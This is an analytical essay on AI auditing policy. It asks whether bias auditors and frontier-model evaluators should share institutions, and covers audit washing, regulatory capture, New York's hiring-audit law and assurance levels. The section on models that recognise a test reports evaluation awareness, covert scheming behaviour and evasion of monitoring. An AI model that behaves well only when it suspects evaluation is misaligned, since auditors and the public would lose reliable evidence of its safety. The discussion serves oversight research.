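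But companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, a problem present-harms advocates know well. The California committee warned that defendants struggle to challenge a court's risk score when the algorithm behind it is proprietary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators (outsiders working inside the companies) could publish. One person familiar with past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge risk. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

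Contracts can resolve some conflicts between a developer's confidentiality and an assessor's freedom to publish. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo Research announced after OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An auditor of a proprietary hiring tool could use the same terms.

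Legal protection for outside testers is another common need. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that many speakers called for it at an October 2024 workshop of academics, industry, civil society and government. The organisers' examples of risk included biased decisions, non-consensual intimate imagery and bioweapons. The secrecy argument therefore justifies separate institutions where publication would be dangerous, but not where a company is mainly protecting its business.

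### Models that recognise a test

The last reason has the least precedent in earlier audits. Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that a model able to distinguish testing from deployment could behave well only during the test. They warned separately that a developer could deliberately train a model to pass an outside audit, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. People design that kind of deception, but a model might learn in training to behave well only under test, without anyone intending it.

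Evaluators now see signs of this in practice. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. The paper proposes an audit protocol that runs on top of existing evaluations and limits the safety claim to what the evidence supports. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models can tell that a particular benchmark is a test.

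Simple systems can also do well in testing and badly in use. The California committee recounts that a sepsis-prediction tool that had scored highly in its developer's internal tests missed two thirds of cases in a 2021 study. A new test on more representative patients can expose that kind of failure, but it may not expose a model that recognises when it is being tested.

Supporters of the shared-capacity view can give a better reply by pointing to how researchers study the problem. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the average effects were small, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The design closely resembles a classic discrimination test, in which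 researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

Goyal and colleagues studied a dishonest developer who gives an auditor the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction could do no better than guess, but accuracy rose with more access to the model's internals. Researchers already worry about this kind of manipulation in fairness audits. A bias auditor may need little access when the company is honest but much more when they suspect cheating, so people concerned with bias and people concerned with catastrophic risk could support the same legal right to look inside a model.

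Finding a problem after the fact would be less useful to auditors of catastrophic risk than to bias auditors, who can still do a great deal with a problem found in last month's decisions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it gives no sign of expecting a check. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

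## The case by accountability researchers against sharing

Some of the people who built the accountability field doubt that it is a good model for governing catastrophic risk. Deb Raji, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, has audited AI systems and helped build open-source tools for other auditors. At a workshop in October 2024, she said that auditors struggle with a lack of protection against retaliation, few common standards for audits and certificates, and little accountability for the companies they audit. She also called for a ban on some uses of AI, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). But in the same talk she argued for more investment in audit tools.

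Objections like Raji's can apply to audits themselves or to sharing them. An objection to audits themselves would hold even if auditors only ever examined hiring software. An objection to sharing arises when one scheme covers both hiring software and frontier models, or when one camp lends its methods and reputation to the other. Only objections to sharing count directly against the shared-capacity view, because supporters of separate instruments want audits too and so face the same objections to audits themselves.

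### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak audit to make a bad system look trustworthy. It can happen without anyone lying. A company and the auditor it hires agree on what the audit will cover, and the auditor reports honestly on those parts. Customers then take the report as approval of the whole product, even though the parts left out may have serious problems.

The AI Now Institute blames audit washing on the lack of agreed standards, drawing on a 2022 paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires companies to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". In AI Now's view, that phrase is broad enough to let an auditor examine only what threatens the company least. The accounting firm Deloitte has proposed using its own methods, because the law sets no specific parameters. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the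 first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on "auditing Facebook", because the harms were too diffuse for any standard template.

Narrow rules can fail as well. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems too narrow to change how employers behave, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

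The policy researcher Keller Scholl raises the same worry about frontier audits in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which compares them to the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans. If somebody at an agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that turned business down lost market share at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and would never be large enough to threaten its survival. Governments had certified these agencies, so a licence alone did not solve the problem. Scholl was criticising a plan for licensed private verifiers of AI models, and his argument would apply just as well to licensed auditors of hiring tools.

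AI evaluators already face this conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new auditor laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The obvious remedy is to change who pays assessors. Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes a pooled fund, so that assessors don't depend on a single client. It also warns that owning shares in an AI company, or hoping to work there, can bias an assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one independent body handle both accreditation and funding. Either arrangement could serve bias auditors as well as frontier evaluators,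 so the remedy for audit washing may be a reason for the two groups to share an institution. But an auditor with a secure income can still examine the wrong things, so somebody also has to set the scope of audits.

Another defence is to ask for patience. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that every recognised assurance profession gained its credibility over decades, usually after market failures and crises. Fathom has an interest in this argument because Scholl attacked its plan. The history may well be right, but it offers little reassurance when the first crisis could be a catastrophe.

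Sharing could allow a firm with a good reputation for auditing hiring tools to sell certification to a frontier developer whose systems it lacks the skill to assess. A regulator could prevent this by licensing auditors separately for each kind of work.

### The burden on outsiders

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* makes a deeper criticism, which would apply even to honest and competent audits. Audits, impact assessments and data-access rules are procedures that require a company to examine, record or disclose something, but unlike bright-line rules, they don't forbid any conduct. AI Now argues that the industry likes such procedures because companies can absorb them as a cost of doing business. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and praised NIST's voluntary frameworks.

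Procedural rules also leave much of the work to people outside the company. A right to see a platform's data helps only if researchers have the time, money and skill to analyse it, and AI Now says that few do. The company can still control access, as Meta did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University. Proposals to involve the communities that a system harms may add to the burden, because they would rely on people with few resources to do even more unpaid checking.

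This burden is heavier for frontier models. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says that only people with access to expensive computing can do the research needed to hold the laboratories accountable, a situation he calls a "tokenocracy" (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). A newsroom could afford ProPublica's investigation, but frontier models would probably get very little scrutiny if their governance relied on outsiders in the same way.

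AI Now also cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who object that work on fairness can crowd out the question of whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. If a face recognition product became equally accurate for everyone, an audit of its accuracy would have succeeded, but a city would still have to decide whether its police should scan crowds at all.

AI Now considers inspections by regulators with a clear legal standard a better model, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago. Investigators there could consider the algorithm alongside other evidence, such as testimony from executives. Another model is the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. AI Now's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* acknowledges a gap in this model, because drug rules take effect when a company markets a drug, and it is unclear whether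 a company that develops AI only for its own use would count as part of the market. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in laws on frontier models.

The reply is that a regulator who inspects companies needs much of the same infrastructure. Inspectors have to know how to test a system, they need documents to compare it with, and incident reports help them decide what to inspect first. AI Now itself calls access to platform data necessary and wants legal protection for the researchers who use it. It objects to audits that replace a regulator, which leaves room for audits that give a regulator evidence. Supporters of separate instruments could accept this too. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a developer might need approval before a risky training run, which is closer to a bright-line rule than to a disclosure duty.

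Industry does not always accept procedural requirements. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), an opinion piece by a long-time advocate of regulation, describes how Colorado cut back its AI law after heavy lobbying. The state dropped both the ban on algorithmic discrimination, which was a bright-line rule, and the impact assessments, which were procedural. At least in Colorado, then, companies found the procedural duties costly enough to oppose.

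### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) focuses on the safety field. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks and copyright. A company can design its technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to change the law, usually by lobbying. They argue that AI companies' protective technologies can do both. Encryption and synthetic data can put information outside the reach of privacy law, and evaluations and alignment techniques can influence future laws.

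According to Yew and Judge, AI companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary if-then commitments of the kind that Karnofsky favours, but describe the science of evaluation as too young to be the basis for legislation. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "nascency" of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI companies also help to pay for research on better tests, through support for the UK's AI Security Institute and grants to academics. In Yew and Judge's account, that research makes the voluntary system look more scientific and binding rules look less urgent. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

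The argument fits the quotations well, but Yew and Judge do not test whether the quoted statements changed any legislator's vote. They also say that safety techniques may be effective. Amodei could benefit from delay and still be right that a law based on bad tests would work badly.

Yew and Judge also cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who made a similar charge in 2019 against "ethical AI". After a run of scandals in 2018, technology companies promoted voluntary principles and "unbiased" facial recognition as alternatives to strict rules. So companies had already used the language of fairness as they now use the language of safety. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to self-regulation. It applies to sharing because respected bias auditors could make a voluntary scheme for frontier models look sufficient by joining it.

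The companies' position has changed since 2024. OpenAI now supports a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). But the White House accord that several companies signed in September 2026 contains only voluntary steps, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

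As an alternative to industry-run standards, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that elected governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. They say that regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, while reliance on industry standards creates a "democratic deficit" by letting private actors make decisions about values that belong to the public. Clark works at Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral party. The plan does answer the complaint about who sets the standard, but Scholl's complaint remains, because private regulators that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and a government would need its own skilled staff to notice.

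### How industry influences regulators

Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to steer the authorities that are supposed to oversee it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies do this, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate), market influence, elusion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The list is based on earlier research and on news reports that seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss.

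They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article separately, marked the mechanisms they saw, then worked through their disagreements.

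All but 11 of the articles contained at least one capture mechanism, with 249 instances in total. Influence on debate and elusion of law were the most common categories. About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The labels were also hard to apply consistently. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanism in common in 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, but another team might well have arrived at a different total.

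A design like this can show that a reputable news agency describes a wide range of tactics, and it gives other researchers a vocabulary for them. It can't show how common capture is or whether any tactic changed a rule, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mainly descriptive and can't establish causal effects on regulation. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency therefore has to rest on other evidence as well. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Interviews can reveal private dealings that no reporter saw, but they depend on what the experts believe and are willing to say.

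The catalogue supports caution about who writes audit standards, since it includes industry consortia that set standards without other interested parties. But it doesn't support abandoning audits, because Birhane and colleagues list independent audits among the ways to resist capture. They also note that large technology companies are major sponsors of FAccT and AIES, the two conferences where much accountability research appears. Accountability researchers therefore can't avoid industry influence just by keeping away from the safety field.

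### Whose harms the auditors look for

The argument most clearly about sharing is that if both camps campaign for third-party audits and the resulting law covers only catastrophic risk, present-harms advocates will have used up their credibility on a system that does nothing for the people they represent.

The Center for Democracy and Technology published an analysis in September 2026 by three writers, including Miranda Bogen, who worked on reducing bias in Meta's products before she founded the center's AI Governance Lab. They found many proposals, including audits of particular uses, licensed verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators inside the companies. They warn that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

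According to Broadband Breakfast, the analysis also warns about capture and "regulatory moats", and notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and so may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. A regulatory moat is a rule that established companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Licensing could create one among auditors too, if only large firms could meet the conditions. These problems can reinforce one another. A company that helps design the scheme can favour tests it already runs, and a test for dangerous biological knowledge probably threatens its everyday sales less than a finding of discrimination would.

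Independent researchers can narrow the scope too. Brundage and colleagues confine their audit proposal to safety and security practices. This matters because risks outside an auditor's working definition can go unexamined, as Nonnecke (2024) points out in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*. A model could then be officially certified without anyone having tested it for bias.

Present-harms advocates fear that sharing will weaken human rights protections, and there is some sign that this happens when one instrument is meant to cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had industry participation. Birhane and colleagues cite an account by Cabrera and others that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional, though this is the judgement of the code's critics.

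Legislators can answer that they can work on both discriminatory decisions and catastrophic events. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2025 California's lawmakers put testing requirements into a bill on the first and legislation on the second. This shows that a legislature can keep both subjects on its agenda, but not that both will survive lobbying equally well.

A narrow scope can even protect civil rights law, because a federal statute in the United States can displace state laws on the same subject. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would displace state laws only on frontier model safety and catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast, so state rules on discrimination would stay in force. In its March 2026 framework, the White House urged Congress to displace state AI laws much more broadly, as MacCleery describes. A civil rights group might sensibly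 prefer a federal law that ignored discrimination to one that covered it weakly and overrode stronger state rules.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete". They want Congress to create one expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and the protection of personal data. Such an agency would be a shared institution, but it would answer the civil rights objection only if its statute explicitly required it to test for discrimination.

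## Whether audit methods carry over

Every audit involves a measurement and a set of arrangements, such as who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and who gets to read the report. Most of the arrangements that accountability researchers developed for auditing biased software seem to suit frontier AI developers too, but few of the measurements do.

### From Gender Shades to frontier auditing

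Gender Shades was a simple audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. They did not need the companies' permission to run the photographs through the software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold for guessing a person's gender from a face. The products misjudged lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time and darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time.

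In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that the publicity worked but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, so we can't tell how much they had improved without being named.

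Brundage and colleagues cite this study by Raji and Buolamwini in their proposal for frontier auditing, as evidence that outside assessment uncovers safety and security problems that developers then fix. The study supports that claim only loosely, because it examined how companies respond to public embarrassment, and a frontier audit would mostly have to work without that pressure. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, a regulator might, and everybody else would get a summary. Brundage and colleagues also cite more relevant evidence from British and American government institutes, which tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, although these accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves.

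The next step was for companies to audit themselves. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people at Google, describes five stages for an internal audit: scoping, mapping the people and teams involved, collecting documents, testing, and a final reflection in which the auditors weigh the results against the company's stated principles. It borrows heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar workflow, from scoping through evidence gathering to a report, but they don't consider a company's own audit team independent enough to reassure outsiders.

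In 2022 two papers turned from how to do an audit to how to organise auditing as a profession. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 practitioners. Ojewale and colleagues cite its findings that 62% used existing tools, such as software kits for measuring fairness, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Four years after *Gender Shades*, the field had plenty of tools but almost no agreed procedure that a frontier auditor could have adopted.

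*Outsider Oversight*, the other paper, compared audits of everything from company accounts to nursing homes and children's toys. Raji and colleagues found that audit systems differ in five main respects:

- how somebody chooses the target and the scope of the audit
- how independent the auditor is
- what privileges the auditor has, such as access to data or protection from lawsuits
- what professional standards apply
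- what has to happen after the audit

These are questions about institutions, and none of them depends on whether the auditor is looking for bias or for bioweapons knowledge.

In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues list the two 2022 papers and the 2020 framework among the earlier work they build on. They cite *Who Audits the Auditors?* again when they call for public registers of conflicts of interest and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. But the lessons they discuss at length come from older industries such as aviation and finance, and from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. They use the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to warn against letting a manufacturer certify itself, and the collapse of Enron to warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

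A footnote shows that the authors knew the work and thought it worth crediting, but not what they would have written without it. The accountability researchers had themselves drawn ideas from finance, aerospace and medicine, so the two lines of work share the same sources. The accountability researchers' own contribution was to work out how rules from those fields apply to companies that sell software, and to show that outsiders with a modest budget could find what official testers had missed.

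### Which risks a frontier auditor would look for

Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to cover at least four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as using a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or nonconsensual sexual images. The second is unintended system behaviour, which ranges from deleting important files to escaping human control. The third is information security, which covers theft or sabotage of the model or users' data. The fourth is emergent social phenomena, which covers harms that grow out of people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

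The list covers more than catastrophic risk. It includes present harms such as fake sexual images and chatbots that feed a teenager's despair. But discrimination, the subject of the founding audits, is in none of the four descriptions. Fairness comes up as a property of AI systems only once in the paper's main text, in a remark about cryptographic certificates that may one day let a developer prove something about a model without revealing it. An auditor could perhaps classify a model's marking down of women's CVs as unintended behaviour, since its developers presumably didn't intend it, but the proposal includes no instruction to look for it.

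Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They found that the categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier systems and those that didn't cause very significant harm. A wrongful arrest after a bad face match would be excluded because face-matching software isn't a frontier system, and one applicant's unexplained rejection might be excluded as too minor. The main text doesn't give the number of incidents that each exception removed, so we can't tell from this check how much of what present-harms advocates care about falls inside the scope.

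The proposal also leaves out companies that only build on other people's models. If an employer screens applicants with software that runs on a frontier model, neither the employer nor the software firm would face a frontier audit. Brundage and colleagues expect separate assessments of high-risk uses to fill this gap, but add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. This supports the shared-capacity view, because as hiring and lending tools come to run on frontier models, bias auditors may need frontier auditors' findings more than the reverse.

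The design does not depend on this scope. Brundage and colleagues say in another footnote that a reader could accept their vision but prefer a different list of risks. A legislature could therefore add discrimination to the list without changing the rules on independence or access, as long as it ensured that some auditors knew how to test for it.

### How far an auditor digs

Financial auditors distinguish between limited assurance, roughly "we noticed nothing wrong", and reasonable assurance, which rests on much more checking. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor verified and how much they took on trust. In the table, an API is the interface through which customers' software uses a model.

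| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What could still slip through | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
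| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Every model in full, plus decisions as managers make them | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Unknown ways of evading checks; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

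Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for every frontier system and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 was already possible in January 2026, and they count the evaluation non-profit METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment soon. Level 4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

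The levels exist because an auditor can be right about the thing examined and still be wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or the company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company with a well-defended public product may leave its most valuable files exposed elsewhere. A bias auditor can make the first two mistakes as easily as a frontier auditor can. But bias audits rarely state a level of confidence, and they could usefully adopt this part of the frontier proposal.

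In practice, the two kinds of audit differ most in the access they require. Gender Shades needed photographs and a customer account. To find out the worst a frontier model could do, an auditor has to test it with its safeguards removed. Companies worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure environments or on company premises. The environment also has to stop the company from watching the tests, or the company could train its next model to pass them. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what was withheld, as accounting standards already provide.

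One way to monitor a company between audits is to place an auditor there permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit resemble this arrangement, but the dispute over what the evaluators may publish shows how much its effectiveness depends on the terms.

### Two calculations

If 500 men and 500 women apply for a job and a screening tool passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have needed to pass 160 women to reach that threshold.

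To do this the auditor needs a list of decisions and the sex of each applicant. The arithmetic is quick, but interpreting the result takes longer. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, and 20 and 14 had passed, the ratio would again be 0.70, but a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance roughly one time in five even if the tool treated both groups alike. A good ratio doesn't prove much either, since a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 and be useless. Raji and colleagues mention that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had gathered its pictures of people's faces.

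If an evaluator asks a frontier model 300 times for help with something dangerous and the model refuses every time, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 1%. A model that fails with probability *p* on each attempt has a (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> chance of refusing all 300 times, and that chance is 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or about 0.0099.

A 1% failure rate would be tolerable in some products, but a model that received a million such requests would fail 10,000 times, and for help with a biological weapon a single failure might be too many. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. That bound would still apply only to requests like the ones in the test, and someone determined to get help will send unusual requests in search of a wording that works.

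The bound gets worse if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 300 trials and always refuses in those, whatever it would do otherwise. Only the other 60 trials then give evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognises all 300, the evaluator learns nothing about its behaviour outside the test. In practice the evaluator doesn't know what share of the trials the model recognised, so they can't correct for it.

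Both examples use the same statistics, so anyone trained to do one calculation could do the other. The hard part of the second job is designing the 300 questions, and experience with impact ratios helps little with that.

### What happened to New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to make bias auditing a legal duty. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Enforcement began in July 2023, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

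The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer could keep using the tool in the first calculation, which had a ratio of 0.70, as long as it published the figure, although a rejected candidate might then use that figure in a discrimination case. The city's rules also let several employers that use the same vendor's tool rely on one audit of their pooled records. The published ratio may then differ from the ratio at any one employer, which is an abstraction error of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe.

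The law's scope is the bigger problem. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the consequences. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that a job applicant should be able to find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

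Those numbers suggest widespread violations but don't prove them, because an employer with no report on its website may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool plays too small a part to count. Neither the students nor an applicant can tell which. The title means that the absence of a report doesn't show whether an employer is complying. An employer that privately learns its ratio is low also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

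The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but the New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors had no special access, so the department had probably lacked the skill or inclination to look properly. Raji and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in other fields, where understaffed agencies wait for complaints or inspect only what looks risky. Waiting for complaints works badly when the people affected don't know that software judged them.

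Local Law 144 had an independent auditor, a standard metric, a public report and a yearly deadline, which is much of what people ask for in a frontier audit law. It failed before the audit stage because nobody outside the companies could tell which of them owed an audit. This is easier in frontier regulation because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a government can name them. But outsiders still can't list the models that exist inside each company, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Their remedies include paying rewards to whistleblowers and accounting for all of a company's computing power, so that a secret training run would leave a gap in the records. These remedies also use employees' knowledge in a way that New York didn't. The city could have asked recruiters, who probably know quite well how much weight a hiring tool's score carries.

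### The tools auditors already have

Auditors of either kind could save time by using each other's software. Ojewale and colleagues conducted 27 interviews at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools, which they sorted by the stage of the audit each one serves. Many were for setting standards or evaluating systems, but far fewer were for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for change. Only 45 were for discovering harms, including complaint hotlines, incident databases and rewards for people who report flaws.

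The people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own, and they struggled to get good data that the audited company hadn't compromised. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own professional contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America. They searched for tools in English and finished collecting them in September 2023. Their catalogue is therefore a fair picture of the tools Western auditors of ordinary AI systems had at that time, but a poor guide to the software for testing dangerous capabilities, most of which came later.

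The pattern is still a difficulty for the shared-capacity view. Most of the tools that present-harms auditors have are for evaluation, the stage that carries over worst. Methods for finding unanticipated harms, or for getting a company to act on a finding, could serve both camps, but they are scarce. Brundage and colleagues found a similar imbalance among frontier assessors at the end of 2025. Most tested what models could do, and comparatively few looked at how the company managed risk or whether its safeguards held up. Both fields seem to have focused on work whose results are easiest to measure.

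### What carries over and what does not

Four parts of an audit system can move from one field to the other with little change.

- The rules on independence. Auditors in other fields have to worry about a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that this limit would be hard to respect with so few frontier developers to audit, and easier if a firm also audited other AI companies. That is a practical reason for one profession to do both jobs. There is also experimental evidence that such rules work whatever the subject. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. Others had an auditor assigned at random and paid from a central pool, with spot checks on the auditor's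 work. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.
- The legal right of access, with secure rooms, confidentiality duties and adverse inferences for refusal. Only the amount of access would differ.
- The format of the report. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, what the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. A bias audit could use the same headings. In New York, a line on exclusions would have told readers whose records had gone into the ratio.
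- Protection for outside researchers. A company can suspend a tester's account or threaten to sue, whether the tester is after racist outputs or instructions for a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith testing, modelled on the way software companies treat people who report security flaws. It would cover both lawsuits and suspended accounts. They want it to depend on responsible disclosure, and they warn against drafting it so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

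Some states have begun to write rules about who may call themselves an auditor. Both fields could also share such rules, though they couldn't share the examinations.

Other things do not carry over, or do so only in part.

- The tests, as the two calculations show.
- The benchmarks. Frontier auditors have no counterpart to the four-fifths rule, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for their audits.
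- The record of outcomes, which for the worst harms would come too late.
- The yearly cycle. Brundage and colleagues say that a frontier audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates that lapse automatically when the system changes in a way that matters. A yearly audit may suit a hiring tool that stays the same all year. It will suit hiring tools less well as more of them come to run on models that somebody else keeps updating.
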